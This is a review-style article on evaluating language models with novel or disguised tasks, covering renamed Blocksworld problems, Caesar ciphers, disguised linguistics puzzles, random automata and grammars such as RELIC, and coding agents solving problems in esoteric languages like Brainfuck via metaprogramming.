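Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eleven tasks on the models of late 2026. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a more recent test of the same kind, but its models, trained with reinforcement learning, are too small to be a good guide to frontier models. On questions whose premises contradict known facts, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on the ordinary set, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2%.

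### Renamed planning problems

Renamed planning problems provide much better data on current models. In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, the solver must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern. The prompt lists the possible actions, what each requires and what it changes. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of actions and relations with uninformative words. Any plan that solves the original problem still works once its names are replaced in the same way.

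In 2024 this small change sharply lowered language models' scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but that conventional models did very poorly on the disguised ones. According to the paper, this suggests that the models were retrieving approximate matches from memory. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, then solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Earlier models had solved a few percent of the disguised problems at most.

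The gap has since narrowed a lot for the best models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and tested models on them with ordinary names and with every name replaced by a random string. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, while the 2024 tests used three to five. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems with ordinary names and 231 with random ones. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones. The best conventional planning program, which is unaffected by names, solved 234.

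Older models still do worse when a familiar problem's vocabulary is changed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the vocabulary of 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, released in 2024, solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half the names replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. Since each problem's shortest solution stayed the same length, the extra failures came from the vocabulary. With only 40 problems, the size of the effect is uncertain.

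### Translating the task back

The main objection to renamed tests, as with Sudoku that uses letters for digits, is that a model may translate the problem back and recall how to solve the familiar version.

Corrêa and colleagues could partly check this because Gemini 3.1 Pro exposes its reasoning. The model regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban as a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, although every name was a random string. It never identified the other four. The total results by domain are as follows.

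| Domains | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 of 180 | 97 of 180 |
| Not recognised: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 of 180 | 134 of 180 |

Gemini lost a net seven problems in each group. If it had depended on naming the domain and recalling how to solve it, it should have lost many more in the group it didn't recognise. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it can't rule out subtler ones, because a model can use a familiar method without naming it and its written reasoning may be incomplete. The domains also differ in difficulty, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

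One reply to the objection is that translation is itself a skill. The model has to build a dictionary from the prompt and apply it consistently throughout a long solution. People do much the same when they learn a second programming language, and this isn't considered cheating. The skill is also far from automatic. KeywordSwap practically gives the model the dictionary, yet most models in that study still failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed the renamed planning problems only with substantially more reasoning, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

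This reply works if the designer wants to know whether a skill survives a change of notation, but not whether a model can devise a new method, because the old method still solves the translated problem. Swapped operators also allow translation. KeywordSwap contradicts habit, but the solver can turn a program in the swapped language into an ordinary one by changing each operator back. Even base-9 addition can be done in decimal, since a model can convert 27 and 62 to 25 and 56, add them to get 81, and convert the result back to base 9 as 100.

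If the original problem and its solution are on the web, a model that translates the test back into the known language might recall the answer. Fresh problems, such as those of Corrêa and colleagues, prevent this, so the model could recall only the method. To make the method new as well, a designer needs rules that no simple dictionary can turn into a known language, such as those of a randomly generated grammar. An agent that can run code may translate even more easily by writing a program to do the conversion.

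### Disguised puzzles and ciphers

Linguistics olympiad puzzles make translation harder because they come without a dictionary. A typical puzzle gives a few phrases in a little-known language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new phrases. LingOly, described in *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), contains 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles set by the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Many national contests post their puzzles and solutions online, so a model may have trained on the answers, and it may also have already learned some of the language.

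LingOly-TOO, a benchmark from 2025, disguises these puzzles by changing their spelling. Suppose an invented language forms the plural of *tala* by repeating its first syllable, giving *tatala*. Replacing t with m, a with o and l with r turns the pair into *moro* and *momoro*. The words are no longer recognisable, but the solver can still spot the repetition. Careless replacements could destroy a pattern that depends on the sounds of particular letters, so linguistics experts designed them for each puzzle. Even the strongest reasoning models of the time scored lower on the disguised versions.

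To undo this disguise, a model would have to recognise the language from its grammar and then reconstruct its spelling. Gemini's recognition of Sokoban shows that this is possible in principle, but it is much harder than reversing a swap stated in the prompt. The drop in scores suggests that models answered some of the original puzzles using knowledge of the language or the puzzle, though it could also partly reflect the difficulty of handling unusual strings of letters.

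That second explanation is a serious problem for cipher tests. A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "a" becomes "d". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposed the cipher as a test because anyone can generate unlimited new messages of similar difficulty. Musawi and Lu had models encode and decode English words and nonsense words, using several shifts.

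With a simple prompt and English words, GPT-4o got 82% right for a shift of 3, 40% for a shift of 6, and 34% for a shift of 9. With nonsense words it got between 16% and 20%. The other conventional models failed almost completely. Musawi and Lu point out that a shift of 3 is by far the most common on the web, and attribute the difference to contamination. The results fit that explanation, but nonsense words also break into less familiar tokens than English words do, which may explain part of the gap between them.

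Musawi and Lu want a benchmark on which contamination gives no advantage, yet they attribute GPT-4o's best scores to exposure to one version of the cipher. An unlimited supply of new messages stops models from memorising answers, but there are only 25 possible shifts, and a developer could generate training examples for all of them. The scores are also old, since Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o in December 2024. In February 2025 they could try only one nonsense phrase on DeepSeek-R1, which decoded it correctly but failed to encode it in five attempts. GPT-4o could already write working code for the cipher, so the test should be trivial for a model that can run code.

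### Languages described without examples

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) at the University of Vermont moved further from existing languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They gave models written rules for fictional languages, with no sample sentences to imitate. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, counting Qwen with and without its reasoning mode as two models, and collected 50 outputs for each model and rule. To challenge the strong claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, they chose rules whose correct output looks very unlike ordinary text.

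One experiment tested whether GPT-4o was following a rule or echoing its prompt. Two prompts listed the same rare letter pairs, but the first asked for a story in ordinary English and the second asked for a story in a language built from those pairs. The median share of rare pairs in the outputs was 0.2% with the first prompt and 57% with the second, so the instruction to use the pairs had a much larger effect than merely listing them.

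Another rule required an irrelevant extra verb beside each main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". When the prompt added that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, every model produced pairs that were less alike. This goes against a strong tendency in normal writing for neighbouring verbs to be related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems, with about 15 rules in one task and 17 in the other. In the easier task, the first system marks the past, present and future with the endings -qw, -jx and -kz. The second system marks them with -jx, -kz and -qw, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. The harder task uses digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. On the harder task, the median similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0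 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched the answer keys exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. The search can't cover the undisclosed training data of GPT-4o or Qwen, but the combination of rules is so unusual that leaked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

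An exact translation under this many rules would be almost impossible to produce by chance or by imitating common strings. A few are enough to establish that a model can sometimes represent relations such as tense and possession separately from the words that normally express them. Failures on other attempts don't undermine this conclusion, because it is only about what the model can sometimes do. The task doesn't require the model to invent a new method, since tense and possession are familiar from every language it knows.

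The experiment can't show how often models manage such abstraction. Fifty outputs give a rough success rate for one model on one rule, with one randomness setting and a few wordings of the prompt. But the researchers developed the rules by trial and error and deliberately worked near the limit of what the models could do, so an average across the rules would mostly reflect their choice of rules. The count of exact matches could also be too low, because some translation tasks may have more than one valid answer. Estimating a general rate would require a defined population of languages and a random sample from it.

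## Sampling new formal languages at random

A designer defines a large set of possible languages, has a program draw some of them at random, and tests models on those. Because the draw is random, a model's average score on these languages estimates how it does across the whole set. If the set is large enough, the training data almost certainly contains none of the languages drawn.

### Automata and grammars

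A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. Since the set is usually infinite, people define it with a machine that accepts its strings or with rules that produce them.

The simplest such machine is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It reads a string one letter at a time, and a table gives its next state for each combination of current state and letter. If it ends in an accepting state, the string belongs to the language. This DFA has three states and three letters:

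| State | On a | On b | On c | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |

On the string "bca", the machine moves from state 0 to state 1, returns to state 0 and stays there, so it accepts. On "bcab" it ends in state 1 and rejects. In effect, it adds up the letters, counting a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and accepts strings whose total is divisible by 3.

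A DFA remembers only its current state, so it can't match up brackets nested to any depth. A context-free grammar can. It is a list of replacement rules, such as these:

```
S → A B
S → A T
T → S B
A → a
B → b
```

Capital letters are placeholders that the rules must replace, starting from S. To produce "aabb", the rules replace S with A T, then T with S B, which gives A S B. Replacing the remaining S with A B gives A A B B, and the last two rules turn this into "aabb". The grammar can't produce "aab", because every replacement of S adds one a and one b. Its language is any number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

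### Drawing a language

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, test whether a model can tell if a grammar in its prompt produces a particular string. Their program makes the questions in five steps:

1. It takes four size limits: the number of letters, of placeholders, of rules that turn a placeholder into a letter, and of rules that turn one into two placeholders.
2. It draws that many rules at random from all the possible ones.
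3. It removes useless rules. In the grammar above, an extra rule T → X B would be useless if no rule replaced X, because the string could never be finished. A rule C → c would be useless if S never led to C.
4. For strings in the language, it starts from S and picks randomly among the applicable rules until only letters remain.
5. For strings outside the language, it strings random letters together and discards any that a parser, a program that checks strings against a grammar, accepts.

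Automata take less work to sample. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) fill every cell of an automaton's transition table with a random state and make each state accepting with probability one half. They discard automata with unreachable states and those in which all states accept or none do. Running the automaton then gives the correct answer to each test question.

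### Counting the possibilities

With n states, k letters and a fixed start state, the table has kn cells with n choices each, and there are 2ⁿ ways to choose the accepting states. That makes n^(kn) × 2ⁿ machines. For three letters:

| States | Machines |
|---|---|
| 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 157,464 |
| 5 | about 10¹² |
| 10 | about 10³³ |

Some of these 157,464 machines are duplicates, because swapping the names of the two non-start states in a three-state machine doesn't change the language it accepts. The swap leaves only 108 machines unchanged, so there are (157,464 + 108)/2 = 78,786 distinct machines, the number that Gupta and colleagues give. Their filters reduce this to 47,790.

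A developer could easily cover a space this small. Olmo 3's 2 million first-stage post-training examples would be enough to include about 40 for each of these machines. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that three-state languages are absent from training data. With ten states, there are more than 10²⁷ machines, even when those that differ only in the names of their states are counted as one, so a trillion training examples would cover less than one in 10¹⁵ of them.

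The number of possible grammars grows even faster. Petty and colleagues prove that n placeholders and t letters allow at least 2^(n³ + nt − 2n) grammars, which is more than 10³²⁵ for ten placeholders and ten letters. Their proof starts with 2n rules that make every placeholder usable. Each remaining rule can then be included or left out, which doubles the count.

Formal languages drawn at random from a large space can still be easy to learn. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, proved that an efficient algorithm can learn to predict almost any large, randomly drawn automaton over a two-letter alphabet from random strings labeled as accepted or rejected. Because random sampling yields typical automata, a benchmark designer who wants the hardest ones has to search for them.

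### Recognising strings from a new grammar

The resulting benchmark, RELIC-500, has 200 grammars, each with all four sizes below 500. Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 grammars and kept the 200 whose sizes were least correlated, to help separate the effects of each size. For each grammar, they aimed for ten strings in the language and ten outside it at every length from 1 to 50.

Guessing yes or no gives 50%. Of the eight models tested in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini at 63.4% and o4-mini at 59.2%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of rules that produce two placeholders, and every model was at or below chance when this number approached 500. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 letters.

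The amount of work can explain this decline, but novelty can't, because a grammar with 20 rules is, for practical purposes, as absent from the training data as one with 480. Standard parsing methods take time proportional to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times the work. The length of the models' reasoning grew much more slowly, peaked at around a tenth of their token limits, and then fell. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the approaches taken by the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible. As strings got longer, these models increasingly stopped applying the rules and guessed from irrelevant features. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, but its length followed a similar curve.

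One flaw in RELIC's design is that a test string's length can hint at whether it belongs to the language. The program chooses the lengths of strings outside the language in advance, but the random rules determine the lengths of strings inside it, and some grammars can't produce ten strings of every length. In the extreme case, no single-letter string ever belongs to the language, because S always becomes two placeholders. A model can reject all of these strings without reading most of the grammar. Petty and colleagues give both kinds of string equal weight in the average, so a model can't gain by always answering no, but it can still use length. The effect is probably small, because most grammars yielded over 90% of the intended strings.

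*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) describes a sampler that avoids most of this problem by choosing a length first, then drawing a string of that length from the language. It also makes some of the strings outside the language by applying a few random edits to strings in it. These near misses are harder to reject than strings of random letters, which often contain an obvious violation. RELIC's released code can also make near misses, but its published scores use only strings of random letters.

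### Learning a hidden automaton from examples

Unlike RELIC, which gives the model the rules, Gupta and colleagues withhold them, so the model has to find the pattern itself. In their completion task, the model gets 30 ten-letter strings from the language of a random three-state DFA and must finish a new string so that the DFA accepts it. In their transducer task, the model gets a single sequence in which a 1 or 0 after each letter shows whether the DFA is then in an accepting state. For example, the adding machine above would turn "bcab" into b0c1a1b0. The model has to predict the 30th output from the first 29.

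The n-gram models used for comparison find earlier places where the last few symbols appeared and predict what usually came next. On the adding machine, this works for two kinds of step. The letter a never changes the output, and b or c after a 1 always gives 0. Together these cover 5/9 of cases. In the rest, b or c follows a 0, and the next output depends on whether the machine is in state 1 or state 2. Both states output 0, so the last output and letter aren't enough to predict the next output.

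The table shows the percentage correct, with prompts that did not explain where the strings came from.

| Method | Completion | Transducer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every three-state DFA | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Best language model | 82.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7 (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Random completion, or the better constant output | 53.3 | 68.9 |

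A simple baseline that only counts short patterns scores higher than the model's 88.7%, so the model's score is no evidence that it worked out the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried the adding machine 1,000 times, with a prompt that described the states as rooms, and never mentioned a sum in its written reasoning.

Gupta and colleagues' results for GPT-5 don't support their strong conclusion that language models can't generalise to entirely novel language problems. When the prompt revealed that a three-state DFA produced the outputs, GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the transducer task, matching the exhaustive search, so it could evidently infer an unfamiliar machine once told there was one. The same hint didn't help on the completion task, where GPT-5 scored 66.0%, but describing the machine as a house with coloured rooms and portals raised its score to 87.5%. These figures come from only 30 machines,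 so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### Sampling whole programs

A grammar can also generate programs. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) defined a small list-processing language with operations such as conditionals and applying a function to every item in a list. They drew programs from its grammar, kept those that ran without errors on three random inputs, and selected 100 that were 4 to 24 lines long. They then translated the programs into Python, so the notation was familiar and only the combinations of operations were new. The model had to predict each program's output.

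For comparison, GPT-4o wrote 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching. Yang and colleagues also changed one operator, keyword or number in each program in both sets to alter its output. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Common functions | Common, altered | Sampled programs | Sampled, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 85.4 | 31.6 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
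| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder 7B gave the original version's output in 55.5% of its answers on altered common functions, but in only 4.8% of its answers on altered sampled programs, for which it had no usual version to recall.

A second experiment gave models both versions of a program and asked them to choose the one they were more confident about. They chose the original 79 to 99% of the time for common functions, but only about half the time for sampled programs. This is indirect evidence that the sampled programs were unfamiliar, and the test also works on closed models. However, the reasoning models of early 2025 solved about 98% of the sampled programs, which were short.

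### Results from 2026

*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which appear to be the newest models in published tests of this kind. It gave them a grammar for controlling a robot on a grid and asked them to turn written instructions into code. The grammar's basic design is fixed, but a program replaces its keywords with meaningless strings and generates the tasks at random. With instructions nested up to ten levels deep, 68.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers obeyed the grammar and 39.5% had exactly the right structure. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 38% and 10%.

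Li, Chen and Yu attribute part of the difficulty to the meaningless keywords, but their baseline with ordinary keywords suggests that this part is small. Mimo-V2-flash, the only model they tested on that baseline, obeyed the grammar in 24.5% of cases with ordinary keywords and 21.5% with meaningless ones, a difference of six programs out of 200. Nesting depth had a much larger effect. With meaningless keywords, the share of the model's programs with the right structure fell from 39% at a maximum depth of 2 to 0.5% at a maximum depth of 20.

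*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the random test closest to RELIC. They generated pairs of languages with invented words and asked models to translate between them using only a grammar with paired rules. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000. Changing the word order made little difference, but changing the script made a large one. GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew, and when the Hebrew included vowel marks it got no sentence right at any length. The score requires an exact match, so one misplaced mark was enough to fail, but the differences between scripts show that having to write the answer in an unfamiliar way can hide a model's ability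 to follow the grammar.

Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, report what looks like a much clearer effect of novelty, although their unseen problems also differ from the public ones in difficulty. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash built correct DFAs for 84 to 90% of problems from textbooks and websites, but for only 21 to 59% of unseen ones. Most of the unseen problems came from random automata with five to eight states, which a program converted into regular expressions, a compact notation for such languages. The researchers rated 41% of the unseen problems as hard, which for the generated ones means deeply nested expressions and solutions with at least 13 states. The public set consists largely of standard exercises, such as recognizing strings that end in "ab".

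A random expression can also disguise a simple language. Shelat and colleagues give this example of an unusual structure, in which + means "or" and * means "repeated any number of times":

`b*a(a+ba)*bb(a+b)* + b*bb*a(a+b)*`

The expression describes strings that start with b and contain an a, or start with a and contain "bb". A five-state automaton recognises them. The language is an ordinary combination of conditions found in textbook exercises, though the expression itself may well be new. Sampling therefore guarantees less novelty than the notation suggests. A designer can detect such cases by minimising each automaton.

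### A new grammar and a familiar skill

Some tests use named languages instead of sampling new ones. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use languages such as a's followed by an equal number of b's. They can generate longer and longer strings, but textbooks have explained these languages for decades. Random grammars remove that problem, but the algorithms for deciding whether a grammar produces a string are still standard course material. Petty and colleagues accept that success on RELIC may only show that a model can apply a known solution to a new case.

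Developers can also train the skill directly. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) released a program that generates random grammars and parsing questions of adjustable difficulty for reward-based training. Training on answers alone may not be enough. Petty and colleagues trained two small Gemma models on RELIC questions with only yes or no as the answer, and the models' accuracy didn't improve significantly. We can't infer from this result what larger models would gain from worked derivations or reward-based training.

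A model that can run code hardly needs practice with such grammars, because it can write a standard parser, paste in the grammar and get the answer in seconds. This works even for grammars on which every model in the RELIC study was guessing.

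## Testing models in rare programming languages

A randomly sampled language is almost certainly new to a model, but most sampled languages only describe strings or very short programs. Benchmark designers who want a complete programming language, with a manual and an interpreter, can pick an existing one that few people use. Such a language is less certain to be new to the model, because a language with a manual on the web probably appears in the training data, though rarely.

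*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models in five esoteric languages, which hobbyists invent as jokes or challenges rather than for useful work. In Befunge-98, one of the five, a program is a grid of characters, and execution can move through it in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that apply to other functions. A Shakespeare program is a play whose dialogue does arithmetic. Each adjective doubles the value of a noun, so "a big big cat" equals 4.

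### Brainfuck step by step

The fifth language, Brainfuck, has eight commands. They act on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and on a pointer that marks the current cell. The commands > and < move the pointer right and left, while + and - change the current cell by 1. A comma reads one character of input into the cell, and a full stop prints the cell as a character. Commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is 0. This program adds two digits:

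```
,>,
[-<+>]
<
------------------------
------------------------
.
```

Computers store the characters "0" to "9" as the numbers 48 to 57. If the input is "23", the cells change as follows:

| After | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| `,` | 50 (the code for "2") | 0 |
| `>,` | 50 | 51 (the code for "3") |
| One pass of `[-<+>]` | 51 | 50 |
| All 51 passes | 101 | 0 |
| `<` and 48 minus signs | 53 (the code for "5") | 0 |

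The full stop then prints "5". Without the 48 minus signs, the program would print "e", whose code is 101.

This only works for single digits with a sum below 10. One of the easy problems in EsoLang-Bench is to add two integers, and the tests for this problem include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25. A solution has to recognise minus signs and spaces and handle numbers too large for one cell, while in Python the same problem takes a line or two.

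### The problems and the prompt

EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems in four tiers of 20, and models attempt all of them in each language. Adding two integers is easy, computing a factorial is medium, and counting the primes up to a given number is hard. The extra-hard tier includes the Josephus problem, in which people standing in a circle drop out at regular intervals until one remains. One of the researchers assigned problems to tiers based on short language-neutral solutions before testing any model. Each problem has six tests, and a program must print exactly the right output on all of them.

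The prompt includes 80 to 140 lines of documentation on the language, with a few short programs. The first easy problem is to write a "Hello World" program, and the Brainfuck documentation already contains one. To check that the documentation was sufficient, one researcher used it to solve most of the problems. That researcher could test each attempt in an interpreter, which a model answering in a single attempt cannot do.

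### How rare the languages are

On 4 May 2026, Sharma and Chopra counted the public GitHub repositories with each language's topic tag. Python had about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The last column shows GPT-5.4's best result across the prompting methods, using its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh").

| Language | Tagged repositories | GPT-5.4's best score, out of 80 |
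|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 |

These ratios depend heavily on the counting method. They imply about 690,000 tagged Python repositories, but *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports 21.5 million Python repositories on GitHub in July 2025. Tags are optional, and a repository tagged "brainfuck" may hold an interpreter written in C and hardly any Brainfuck.

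In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) instead compared the number of files in each language in an open collection of code. The collection held roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, and one Shakespeare file for every 10 million. Depending on the method, Brainfuck is either hundreds of times or roughly 100,000 times rarer than Python, but about 2,000 repositories are still more than enough to teach a model some of it.

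### Results without tools

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the best scores of the five models tested ranged from 0 to 11.2%, and the models solved only easy problems. GPT-5.4 had the top score, solving 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98 with a method that ran its program, reported the results and let it revise the program up to five times. With a single attempt, it solved 2.

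Putting three worked programs in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra take this as a sign that models learn little from examples in a language their training barely covered. But the gains varied, and GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 problems to 7 in Befunge-98. The three worked programs also solve three of the benchmark's own easy problems, so a model could apparently have gained 3.75 points just by copying them. Most models gained much less, and none solved anything in Whitespace, which suggests that some had trouble producing a correct program even when the prompt contained it.

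The failures followed two patterns. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15 to 20% of GPT-5.4's attempts had invalid syntax, while 35 to 60% ran but gave the wrong output. The model typically chose a suitable algorithm but translated it incorrectly, for example by moving the pointer one cell too far. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of attempts failed before running. In Shakespeare, for instance, programs had characters speak before they had come on stage.

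Sharma and Chopra attribute the two patterns to scarcity, saying that the models have learned the syntax of the two better-known languages but not that of the other three. Their own counts don't quite fit this, because Befunge-98, one of the first two, has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace. The languages also differ in how easy it is to write an invalid program. Shakespeare has a strict grammar, but any text with balanced brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, so most mistakes in Brainfuck show up as wrong output.

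The score of zero on Whitespace is harder to interpret. Models often put visible text around their answers, such as formatting marks or an introductory English sentence, and Sharma and Chopra report that the interpreter rejected this text. But they also describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters, which is the usual rule. Under that rule, a few formatting marks might have been harmless, although the spaces in an English sentence would still have counted as commands.

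### What changed after March

These results come from the May 2026 version of the paper. The first version, from March, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking instead of their successors. It also used a different GitHub count, by which the esoteric languages were 1,000 to 100,000 times rarer than Python.

Sharma and Chopra also claim less in the May version. In March, they wrote that success on the benchmark "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer". In May, they called the results consistent with scarcity and said that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it models see in training.

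The best scores barely changed between March and May, which is odd because the researchers had tested a newer model and changed the sampling settings. With the revision method, GPT-5.2 solved 9 easy problems in Befunge-98 and 5 in Brainfuck in March, and GPT-5.4 solved the same numbers in May. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in these figures.

### Agents that write Brainfuck in Python

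In the March version, OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent with access to an interpreter, solved 11 of the 20 easy Brainfuck problems, more than any model without one. This was a hint that tools would matter. In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported a full test of six coding agents on the same problems. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session. It could write files, run programs as often as it liked, and keep its files for later problems. For each problem, it could submit up to three programs, and after each submission it learned how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed. The table gives the number of problems solved.

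| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 missed one problem out of 320, for an average of 99.7%. Over three sessions, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems. The esoteric languages separated the six agents much more clearly than SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real Python software, where their scores are within 6.6 points of each other.

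The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a strategy the researchers call metaprogramming. Nothing in the prompt suggested it. Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand, and they were short. To add two integers, it submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a small Python library for generating Brainfuck, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed all six tests.

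A simplified piece of such a library might look like this:

```
def add(source, target):
    go_to(source)
    emit("[-")
    go_to(target)
    emit("+")
    go_to(source)
    emit("]")
```

Here `emit` adds text to the Brainfuck program, and `go_to` adds the right number of > or < commands to reach a cell. If the pointer is on cell 0, then `add(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`, which contains the loop from the earlier example. The Python program keeps track of the pointer, so the agent no longer has to. Opus also stored each number as a row of decimal digits with a separate cell for the sign, so 999 + 1 no longer overflowed. It had in effect written a small compiler, and could then build functions for comparing, multiplying and printing numbers and reuse them in later problems.

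### Forbidding the strategy and sharing it

Sharma and colleagues then required the two best agents to write their programs directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98.

The agents' success depended on being able to write their generators in a familiar language, but it didn't have to be Python. When they had to use JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 of the Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 63. With Rust, they solved 79 and 55.

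To enforce the ban, the researchers also took away the agents' access to the command line, which agents can use for other purposes, such as running a large batch of tests. Some of the drop in score may come from losing those other uses rather than from losing the generators.

A second experiment gave weaker agents the strategy in two forms. In one, the prompt included written advice drawn from Opus's successful session, such as using Python to generate the code and storing numbers as decimal digits. In the other, the agents also received helper code from the stronger agents, but no solutions. The table again shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

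| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The Brainfuck results fit the researchers' explanation that the middle-ranking agents could use a good library but couldn't build one, even when the prompt described it. Haiku couldn't put the parts together either way.

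The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain. The helper code was only a small simulator for checking programs, and the agents could already run programs locally. Yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with the helper code, up from 15 without it.

More testing did not make up for the lack of a strategy. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of local runs allowed for each problem from three to unlimited. Opus solved more problems when allowed more runs, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout.

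### Which conclusions survive

GPT-5.4 appears in both papers, so its scores show how much the protocol matters. It solved 0 Whitespace problems in the first paper and 80 in the second, while its Brainfuck score rose from 5 to 79. These gaps are far too large for small inconsistencies in the first paper to explain.

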